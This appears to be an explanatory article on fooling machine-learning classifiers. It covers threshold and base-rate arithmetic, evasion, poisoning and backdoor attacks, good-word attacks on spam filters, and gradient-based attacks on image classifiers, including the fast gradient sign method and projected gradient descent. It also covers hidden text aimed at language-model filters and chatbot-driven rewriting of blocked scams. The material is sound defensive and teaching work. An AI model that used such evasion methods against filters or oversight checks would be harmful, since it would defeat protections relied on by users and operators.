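# Fooling machine-learning classifiers: deliberate deception, ambiguous conditions and defences

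## How classifiers decide, and two ways they go wrong

A classifier is a trained program that assigns an input to one of several categories. Classifiers mark email as spam or not spam, read road signs from a car's camera, and sort software into safe and malicious. Developers collect examples, attach the correct category (the label) to each one, and run a training procedure that searches for a rule to reproduce those labels, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The rule will sometimes give wrong answers, for two broad reasons. Sometimes a person who gains from the error designs the input to cause it. At other times nobody is trying to mislead, and the evidence is poor, unfamiliar or open to more than one reading.

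### From labelled examples to a score

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, built a small classifier of a common type to detect phishing pages (web pages that imitate a bank or a shop in order to collect passwords). They started with 30,000 saved pages, half phishing and half harmless, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Their code turned each page into a list of features, which are measurable properties such as its login forms, its scripts and the make-up of its footer. The training algorithm, a random forest, built a collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the features. The share of trees that classify a new page as phishing can serve as a score between 0 and 1. On the test pages, the detector caught 98% of the phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones.

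Other classifiers reach a score by other routes. A linear classifier multiplies each feature x by a weight w and adds up the products, plus a constant b:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training starts with arbitrary weights. The program computes the loss, a number that grows as the scores depart from the labels, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A neural network stacks layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear step between them. It usually takes raw pixels or characters as input, so it learns the useful features during training and nobody has to list them. With more than two categories, the program computes a score for each and returns the category with the highest.

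To turn a single score into a yes or no, the operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary. Training fixes the boundary's position only where there were examples on both sides of it. Elsewhere the boundary still exists and the program still returns an answer, but no example supports that answer.

### Thresholds and base rates

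A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags as bad, and a false negative is a bad item that it lets through. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. In practice, no threshold eliminates both errors, because the scores for good and bad items overlap.

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose the score is a true probability, so that of all items with a score of 0.2, one in five really is bad. Then flagging an item pays whenever its score exceeds

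cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

A bank that loses 99 times as much from a missed fraud as from a needless phone call should flag any transaction with at least a 1% chance of being fraudulent. In practice, a classifier's scores are seldom true probabilities for the setting where it is used. The phishing detector was trained on equal numbers of phishing and legitimate pages. Even if its scores were perfect probabilities for that mix, a page with a score of 0.9 would have less than a 1% chance of being phishing on a network where only one page in 1,000 is phishing.

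The base rate is the share of all inputs that belong to the category the operator is looking for. When it is low, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the items it flags. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 items are bad, and a classifier flags 95% of the bad items and 1% of the good ones. It flags 950 bad items and 9,990 good ones, so fewer than one flag in eleven is right. The table compares this case with looser and stricter thresholds, using invented but plausible rates, and with the same classifier under attack.

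| Setting | Bad items caught | Bad items missed | Good items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold (99% of bad, 5% of good) | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Middle threshold (95% of bad, 1% of good) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Strict threshold (70% of bad, 0.1% of good) | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41.2% |
| Middle threshold, adversary halves detection to about 50% | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% |

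The last column is the precision. With a base rate π, a true positive rate TPR (the share of bad items caught) and a false positive rate FPR (the share of good items flagged), it equals

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

When π is small, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Catching all 1,000 bad items at the middle threshold would raise the classifier's precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through a similar case for a defence against callers who use faked video or voices. With 100 attacks among 100,000 calls, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest calls has a precision of 8.3%. If one call in 100 is an attack, its precision rises to 47.6%, and if one in 10,000 is, it falls to 0.9%. Interrupting only 0.1% of honest calls would raise precision in the original case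 to 47.4%.

Ignoring this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy, a term that *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Bar-Hillel in 1980. Specialists also fall into it, because they usually summarise a classifier's quality by the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. That area stays the same however rare the bad items are. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a test of programs that detect AI-made images, a combination of several detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of one detector alone. At a base rate of 1%, precision was 12.8% for the combination and 56.5% for the single detector.

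A stricter rule helps up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people once enough of their attributes match a profile. As the required number of matches rises, false alarms fall very fast, but the system also misses more real targets, and precision improves more slowly than the drop in false alarms would suggest. If the requirement is high enough, the system flags almost nobody.

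An adversary is a person or group who gains from a wrong classification and acts to cause it. In the table's last row, an adversary has altered the bad items and the classifier catches only half of them. Misses rise from 50 to 500, but the total number of flags drops only from 10,940 to 10,490, and the share of all items classified correctly drops only from 99.0% to 98.95%. An operator who watches either figure would probably notice nothing. To find the missed items, someone has to inspect those that the classifier passed, of which about one in 2,000 is now bad. The operator could lower the threshold to recover the lost detections, but this would cause many more false alarms, so the attack can harm the defender even when it fails.

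### What an adversary wants, knows and can change

Calling a classifier "resistant to attack" means little without specifying the attack. A threat model states what the adversary wants, knows and can change. The most widely used vocabulary for threat models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

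The two attacks that matter most here occur at different stages. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes an input so that an already trained classifier mislabels it. The altered input is an adversarial example if a person would still label it correctly. In a poisoning attack, the adversary corrupts the data used to train or update the classifier, for instance by adding examples with the wrong label. In a backdoor attack, which is a type of poisoning, the poisoned examples all carry a small mark, such as a patch in the corner of a picture, and the trained classifier errs whenever that mark appears.

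Goals differ as well. Most evaders want particular wrong answers, which Vassilev and colleagues class as an integrity violation. A poisoner may prefer an availability breakdown, in which the classifier becomes so unreliable that people stop using it. In the million-item example, a poisoner who raised the false positive rate from 1% to 10% would bury the 950 true flags among 99,900 false ones, without hiding a single bad item. (The taxonomy has a further class for attacks on privacy, which aim to extract training data or the model itself.)

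An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the classifier, including its structure and weights. The attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each part of the input would affect the score, and then change the parts with the greatest effect. Few outsiders have this access. Researchers study the white-box case mainly as a worst case, because a classifier that withstands it should also withstand weaker attackers. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and use each answer to adjust the next attempt. This is harder if the system returns only the category and not its score, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model but not its weights.

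A transfer attack needs few or no queries to the target classifier. The attacker trains a substitute classifier for the same task, uses full knowledge of the substitute to create inputs that fool it, and sends those inputs to the target. This often works, apparently because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar decision boundaries. Keeping a classifier's weights secret therefore protects it less than one might expect.

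Whether real attackers use such elaborate methods is disputed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their own expertise. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, which operators do not open to outside queries. The lack of such incidents in the database is weak evidence, since a victim may never learn why a classifier failed, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot prove the claim in their title. Still,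 simple tricks are a sensible starting point for a threat model, because an attacker has no reason to put in more effort than the job needs.

### Doubt without an adversary

Many errors involve no attacker. Vassilev and colleagues leave these outside their taxonomy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research that shares NIST's title, also treats natural changes in the data as a separate subject. This division makes sense for a field that studies attacks, but it is less useful to an operator who sees a wrong answer and doesn't know whether an attack caused it.

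The evidence may be degraded or missing. If rain smudges a handwritten postcode until one digit could be a 1 or a 7, no amount of training will let a classifier recover it from that digit alone, though the name of the town may show which it is. Similarly, Ho and colleagues describe how video-call software and social networks compress video, which can erase the faint traces that a detector uses to tell faked video from real.

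A classifier can go wrong when an input is unlike its training data. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. For example, a supermarket scale that recognises fruit by camera might be trained only on apples and pears. If a shopper weighs a quince, the picture is sharp and anyone who knows quinces could name the fruit, but the scale has no quince category, so it returns "pear". Its score may still be high, because the score only compares the available categories and may not show that none of them fits.

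People may also disagree on the label, even when the input is clear and familiar. If a customer writes that a restaurant was better than expected, one reader may label the review as praise and another as a complaint. The label in the training data then depends on who read the review, and the classifier's measured error rate will include some disagreement between readers. If two careful readers differ on five reviews in every 100, a classifier that matches one of them 99% of the time has learned that reader's habits.

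A better sensor or a second source of information helps with the postcode, and new training examples help with the quince. The review needs a clearer definition or a category for mixed opinions. Engineers can also have the classifier abstain, which means it declines to answer and passes the case to a person.

### Where deception and doubt meet

An attacker who wants to cause a wrong answer with the least effort will look for inputs near the decision boundary, where a small change is enough. An honest observer would often be unsure about these inputs too. The attacker can also make an input ambiguous by removing the evidence the classifier depends on.

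Apruzzese and colleagues found this at a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector sends pages close to its boundary to human analysts. They counted 9,000 such pages in July 2022; Vassilev and colleagues, describing the same study, give 4,600. Even the lower count comes to about 150 pages a day. The great majority were out-of-distribution, unlike anything in the training set. Among the rest, the researchers identified 100 that they judged adversarial, in which phishers had crudely cropped, masked or blurred the images on the page. A blurred logo looks the same whether a phisher blurred it or a designer saved it badly, so an analyst cannot tell attacks from accidents by image quality alone.

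However, that pile contains only pages that left the detector in doubt. An attacker who had computed a precise change could have moved a page well past the threshold, and the page would never have reached an analyst, so the study could not count such attackers.

A phishing page must fool people as well as the classifier. Yuan and colleagues tested this by asking 470 participants to judge screenshots of real and fake pages. The researchers altered phishing pages in four ways that got them past their own detector: extra images in the footer, typing errors, a visible password and a new background. Pages with typing errors fooled people less often than unaltered phishing pages, while the other three kinds fooled them about as often. The pages that real phishers had got past a company's detector were easier for people to spot than ordinary phishing pages. All the participants knew that the study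 was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than people usually are when logging in to a bank.

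## Spam filters and the senders who adapt to them

A spammer writes every word of the message that a spam filter scores, and can send a new version as soon as the filter blocks the old one. Few classifiers face an opponent with so much freedom. Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied how spammers and filters adapt to each other.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The standard spam filter of that period was a naive Bayes classifier. Yerazunis (2004) reported in *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* that most filters of this kind levelled off at about 99.9% accuracy.

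Training consists of counting. The program takes a pile of spam and a pile of legitimate mail and works out what share of each pile contains a given word. Suppose that "refinance" appears in 8% of the spam and 1% of the legitimate mail, and "Thursday" in 3% of the spam and 5% of the legitimate mail. A word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, so "refinance" has a weight of ln(8/1) = +2.1 and "Thursday" has a weight of ln(3/5) = −0.5. To score a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words:

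score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + the sum, over the words, of ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The first term reflects the base rate and is zero when half of all mail is spam. The filter blocks a message if its score exceeds a threshold. The filter is a linear classifier whose weights come from counts. It is "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence, even though words like "mortgage" and "refinance" usually appear together.

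If a message scores +4.0 and the threshold is 0, the filter estimates odds of about 55 to 1 that it is spam. The sender keeps the sales pitch and adds harmless words such as "Thursday" at the bottom, each of which lowers the score by 0.5. Eight of them bring the score to exactly 0, and a ninth takes it to −0.5, so the filter delivers the message. An operator who worries about losing legitimate mail might raise the threshold to +2, but then five added words would be enough.

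### Finding the right words

The trick works only if the sender knows which words have negative weights. Paul Graham, a programmer who helped to popularise Bayesian filters, argued in 2002 that spammers had no way of finding out, because the words that most strongly indicate legitimate mail are the names of the recipient's friends and terms from the recipient's work, which differ for each person.

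John Graham-Cumming, of the POPFile spam filter project, tested whether adding words to spam could get it past a filter, and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attempts against POPFile. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, each message also contained a web bug, a remote image that alerts the sender when the recipient's mail program loads it. Whenever a message got through, he gave its added words to a second Bayesian classifier, which gradually learned what POPFile would accept. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. He considered the method impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it.

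An easier source of words weakens Graham's argument further. In the mailing-list post *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported that his filter associated about 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address on the public internet purely with legitimate mail. This method was less effective than using feedback, but a spammer who already collects addresses from web pages could collect the words at the same time.

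Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words a sender must add to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in early May 2004. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up word weights but is trained to find the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. They set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, then calculated how many added words would bring the median blocked message down to the threshold, letting half of the blocked spam through.

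When senders had no feedback from the filter, their choice of words mattered a great deal. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Common English words helped, but it took roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words that were common in ordinary writing and rare in spam worked much better, as the table shows.

A sender who could submit test messages needed even fewer words. To find them, the sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and changes words until a blocked message and a delivered one differ by a single word. The blocked message is now just above the threshold. The sender adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and any word that gets it through must have a negative weight. A longer search also finds the strongest of these words.

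| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Informed guess, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Short search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Long search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on unaltered mail, yet nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it, because its training had given some words very large weights. Whether 69,000 test messages are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Both filters became easier to fool when they briefly tried a false positive rate of 5%, as the example with the raised threshold would suggest.

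Careless changes achieve much less. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small neural language model to recognise spam among text messages, with 98.75% accuracy. They then altered a few spam messages by swapping letters for digits, adding stray spaces and ending with a polite phrase, but the model still caught them all. They chose these changes in advance and did not search for better ones, so their result resembles Graham-Cumming's failure with random words. It doesn't show how well the model would work against a sender who learns from each blocked message.

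### The sender's best move and the filter's reply

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the sender each have gains and losses. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 point for each message it classifies correctly and loses 1 for each spam message it delivers. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate message, depending on the version of the game. The sender gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 point for each word added.

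For every message that the filter would block, the sender's best move is to find the cheapest set of changes that takes it past the threshold. The sender makes those changes only if

cost of the cheapest disguise < gain from delivery

With these numbers, adding more than 20 words is never worthwhile for the sender. The sender starts with the words that the filter treats as the strongest signs of a legitimate message and stops as soon as the score falls far enough.

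The filter can use the same reasoning in reverse. When a message x′ arrives, plain naive Bayes estimates how likely a spammer is to write x′. The improved filter also considers every more blatant message x whose cheapest disguise would be x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original x that the sender would turn into x′

If the sender would have no reason to alter x′, then x′ itself counts as one of the originals. A message that falls just on the legitimate side of the threshold and contains several of the strongest innocent words now looks suspicious, because disguised spam would look like that.

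Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages, with a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the sender could add words. The improved filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the plain filter had blocked two legitimate messages. The sender's tampering helped with those two because a sender who disguises nearly everything seldom sends obvious spam, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

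The recovery depends on the generous assumption that each player knows the other's costs and the sender knows the filter exactly. The improved filter also expects the sender to choose the lowest-cost disguise, so a sender who added a few more words than necessary might well escape it. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped the assumption about the sender's knowledge and gave efficient methods for working out a linear filter's weaknesses from how it classifies test messages. None of this requires the gradient calculations that attackers use against image classifiers.

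### When an attack is almost certain

By the sender's rule, someone will almost certainly try to fool a classifier if the person who would profit from an error controls the input and can change it for less than the error is worth. These conditions hold for spam, and only one of thousands of senders needs to notice. Whether the attempt succeeds depends on the filter.

These conditions don't hold everywhere. A person who tricks a postcode reader only delays their own letter, so nobody has a reason to try. Someone with storm insurance might profit if a program misread a satellite picture of clouds, but they can't change the clouds. Spammers do have a reason to evade filters, because mail providers now filter almost everybody's mail by default, including that of people who might buy, and a phishing message doesn't need a willing customer. Techdirt's *Sophisticated Spam* (2003) suggested that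 spammers waste their time by evading filters, since people who use them have already shown that they don't want the offers, but this assumes that only uninterested people have filters.

The sacrifice and effort an attack requires vary more than any other condition. Some changes damage what the sender is trying to achieve. Dalvi and colleagues also ran their game with a sender who could only replace words with synonyms, so that the pitch kept its meaning. Plain naive Bayes then missed 408 spam messages instead of all 481, and the improved filter missed 164. An attack can also work but take too much effort to be practical. In 2006 Graham-Cumming tried to dilute what a filter had learned about spam by sending it messages to learn from, each containing one random eight-letter word. He needed 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages through.

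In *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer (2017) applies a version of the argument to national security. Kegelmeyer works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and treats the existence of adversaries as a defining feature of national security data. These adversaries try to understand the methods in use and produce data that will defeat them. They can often attempt poisoning, evasion or both, and can prepare by studying a private copy of a publicly deployed model. Kegelmeyer takes the adversary's motive for granted and says little about the resources an attack requires. This is a weakness, because disguising a physical object may take far more resources than adding nine words to an email.

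Kegelmeyer also shows how an adversary could corrupt training without the defender noticing. He trained decision trees on 500 examples to classify products as pass or fail. When he flipped labels at random, he had to change nearly 200 before accuracy on new products dropped noticeably, and the defender's usual check on the training data revealed the damage. When he flipped the labels of whole groups of similar examples, changing 100 labels cut real accuracy to about 60%, while the check still showed about 90%. Spam filters are exposed to this kind of attack because many of their labels come from users who click "report spam", and spammers can open accounts and do the same.

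### Evasion and retraining

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. They attacked their own filters by adding words from a list of 1,000 to each blocked message until it got through or had 100 extra words. The naive Bayes filter then blocked 63% less spam after a short search for words and 87% less after a long one, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less after either. They retrained both filters on a set of 5,000 messages that included altered spam, and gave those messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The added words in the final test came from the same lists, so the recovery would last only until senders found new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than senders can find them.

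Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which the sender and the filter each adapted to the other, and the process never stabilised. The sender picked the words that looked most innocent. Once the filter was retrained on spam containing those words, they stopped helping the sender, who switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam, so the next round of training made them look innocent again. The filter's results therefore swung between two levels, although the improved filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round.

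Retraining also gives spammers a way to influence the filter. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter began to associate those words with spam and blocked legitimate mail that contained them. Its precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The researchers proposed ignoring common words, but this also removes some useful evidence. In *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* (2008), Zdziarski recalled that most filter developers had expected statistical filters to adapt on their own and end the contest with spammers. He complained that machine learning had instead turned into a game of cat and mouse.

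Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign that advertised business loans. On 9 February 2026, the sender began inserting an invisible character into words such as "funding". Recipients saw a normal word, but a program searching for "funding" would miss it because the character separated "fun" from "ding". Microsoft had built a detector for these characters to catch hidden instructions to AI assistants. The detector fired on about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Daily detections peaked at 2.37 million later that month and dropped sharply after 15 May. The campaign had started before the sender adopted the trick and continued after the sender abandoned it.

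The invisible characters made the messages easier to recognise, because ordinary mail almost never contains them. The exceptions are the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which set off false alarms in the first version of the detector. Microsoft reports that other layers of its filter, including checks on the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the characters. The trick may have worked better against other companies' filters, especially any that search the text without first removing invisible characters.

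### Language models on both sides

The good-word attack has returned in a form that also targets filters based on large language models. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes over a million phishing messages since April 2026 that promised gift cards or reward points and contained hidden stories or notes full of words such as "puppy", "rhythm" and "book". Formatting instructions shrank this text to nothing or moved it off the screen. A language model that reads the email's source code processes the hidden text along with the scam and may classify the whole message as harmless. Barracuda sells email security and counted the messages it detected, so its figure doesn't show how many got past a filter. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, based on monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, also reports growing use of hidden text, partly to mislead the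 part of a filter that identifies an email's language.

Filters can counter hidden text by judging what the recipient will see. Microsoft's filter can take a picture of the message and read the text from the picture, which removes both invisible characters and hidden stories. A large difference between the visible text and the source code is also a warning sign.

Language models also make it easier to find a version of a message that gets through. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 criminal kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and has chatbots rewrite the blocked ones until they pass. This is Graham-Cumming's feedback method from 2004, except that the software can rewrite the whole message instead of adding words. It probably also weakens the protection that Dalvi and colleagues found when the sender had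 to preserve the meaning, because a chatbot can rephrase an entire pitch and isn't limited to single synonyms. In June 2026, Google sued a suspected Chinese cybercrime group that it accuses of using its Gemini model for such work (*Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says*, Claims Journal, 2026).

Google uses Gemini for defence too. WTOP's *AI is a gold mine for spammers and scammers* (2026) reports the company's figures for advertising, where the problem is much the same as in email. In 2025 Gemini caught over 99% of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them, and the number of advertisers suspended by mistake fell by 80%. The 99% can only include violations that Google eventually discovered. The fall in mistaken suspensions is more informative, since a stricter filter that was no better at telling legitimate advertisers from bad ones would have made more such mistakes.

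### Mail that one person wants and another reports

Some mail is hard to classify even though its sender hides nothing. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* points out that a message is spam because someone mailed it blindly to many people, not because of what it says. A filter that reads only the text relies on spam tending to have its own vocabulary. That works for advertisements for miracle cures but not for a shoe shop's weekly offers. Customers who signed up for the offers want them, while people whose addresses the shop bought from a broker regard the same email as spam.

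People also disagree about what counts as spam. *All about “Spam”* distinguishes unsolicited commercial email from unsolicited bulk email, and notes that some people want different rules for religious, political or charitable messages. Lowd and Meek defended their false positive rate of 10%, which would be intolerable in practice, partly by arguing that Hotmail's users had mislabelled some messages and disagreed about others. They therefore considered the raw error rates meaningless and only compared the filters with each other.

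Email providers deal with part of the problem by adding categories and learning from each user. Gmail puts much marketing mail under a separate "Promotions" tab. La Opinión's *Gmail se está llenando de spam y no es tu culpa* (2026) describes a fault in January 2026, not caused by an attack, that put promotional messages and newsletters into people's main inboxes. The article advises readers to report spam and move misplaced messages, because Gmail uses these corrections to sort later mail. The corrections are ambiguous too, since some people click "report spam" on newsletters they signed up for but no longer want.

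Spammers can take advantage of this uncertainty. The senders of the fake loan offers that Microsoft tracked sent their mail through ActiveCampaign, a marketing platform that many legitimate businesses use. The platform's servers had a good reputation, and it routed every customer's links through its own web addresses. A filter that blocked all mail from those servers would also have blocked newsletters that people had asked for.

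## How small changes to a picture change its label

A spammer can defeat a linear filter with a few well-chosen words, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change thousands of pixel values, each by too little for a person to notice. Researchers began studying such changes partly because the correct label is not in doubt. If two pictures look the same to everyone, a classifier that labels them differently must be wrong about one of them.

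### From a handwritten 3 to an ostrich

In 2013 two groups worked out how to compute changes to a picture that make a classifier mislabel it. One method comes from *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), which first appeared at a conference in 2013. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 small grey images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They then took a correctly labelled 3 and changed its pixels a little at a time, in the direction that lowered the score for "3" fastest. The classifier soon labelled the picture as a 7, although it barely resembled one. Neural networks were harder to fool. In a test on PDF files, small changes to most of the malicious files hardly altered a network's score, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack had no direction to follow.

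Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked networks that recognise objects in photographs. For a picture x and a wrong label l of their choice, they searched for the change r that made

c · (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

as small as possible, while keeping every pixel value within its normal range. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network's score for the wrong label rises. By trying different values of c, the program found a change close to the smallest that worked. On AlexNet, a well-known network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, they produced a set of altered pictures that the network labelled "ostrich". The pixel values typically moved by 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The search succeeded on every picture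 they tried, for every network. They called the results "adversarial examples".

Random noise causes far fewer errors than changes computed to fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still labelled half of them correctly. The computed changes also transferred to other classifiers. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units fooled a smaller network 20% of the time, while random noise of a larger average size never did. Across all the pairs of classifiers the team tested, the transfer rate ranged from 2% to 87%.

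In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) object to dating the field from this 2013 discovery, as is common, and trace it instead to spam research from 2004. They regard the padded emails in that research as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. The 2013 result was still surprising because the altered photographs looked unchanged, unlike spam padded with visible extra words, and they fooled some of the best image classifiers of the time.

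### One step along the gradient

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented a faster method that computes the gradient only once.

Write the picture as a list of n pixel values, x₁ to xₙ, and let J(x, y) be the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low score. If the attacker adds a small change η to the picture, the loss becomes approximately

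J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The attacker also has a perturbation budget ε, the most by which any single pixel value may change. Each term in the sum involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can deal with them separately: add ε where the gradient is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

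altered picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

The loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, and a small example shows how the effects add up. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, because each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Suppose the classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01 and the budget is 8/255, or eight brightness levels. Changing one value by the full budget moves the score by about 0.031 × 0.01 = 0.00031, which is negligible. If every change pushes the score the same way, the total is

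0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the score is a logarithm of odds, as in the naive Bayes spam filter, this could lower the estimated chance that a picture shows a truck from 71% to a little under 50%, with hardly any visible difference. Random noise is a poor attack because most of its changes cancel out. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by tossing a coin, the score would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

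Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. A budget of 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits easily because the originals are almost pure black and white. A deep network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten categories, mislabelled 87% of the altered pictures and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. An operator who sent only low-confidence pictures to a human reviewer would have missed most of these errors.

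### Many small steps

The single step relies on the gradient at the original picture, and the gradient may point elsewhere once the picture has changed. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and made the method, called projected gradient descent, the standard test. Each step is

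next picture = Π( current picture + α · sign(gradient of J at the current picture) )

where α is the step size. Π stands for the projection, which moves any pixel value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of 8 levels, for instance, a pixel value that began at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. (The attacker is climbing the loss, and the word "descent" comes from treating this as going down the loss with its sign reversed.) To obtain a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

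Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One step with a budget of 2 levels halved the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly. Raising the budget did not make the single step more effective until about 32 levels, and beyond that it began to make the pictures unrecognisable to people too. Repeated small steps made finer changes and caused more errors than a single step at modest budgets. An attack that aimed for the label to which the network gave the lowest probability, such as "airplane" for a dog, succeeded on most pictures even with a fairly small budget.

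The number of steps also affects how safe a classifier appears. Its robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each one within the budget. Mądry and colleagues measured this for a CIFAR-10 network that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked pictures with their correct labels. The network labelled 87.3% of untouched pictures correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 56.1% after one step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after twenty. Testing with only the single-step attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

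A stronger attack could lower the figure further. To see how likely this was, Mądry and colleagues started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The altered pictures were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is experimental evidence, not a guarantee, because the runs could have missed a rare picture with a much higher loss.

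### Are networks too linear?

Researchers know how to compute these changes but disagree about why they work. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed their success to the adding-up effect in the example above. Designers build neural networks to behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train, so thousands of small changes could add up in them much as they do in a linear classifier. This would explain why classifiers without hidden layers are vulnerable and why a single-step attack often works on deep networks. It would also help explain why training on random noise gives little protection. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size as the attack still mislabelled 86% of the attacked digits, compared with 89% for a network trained normally.

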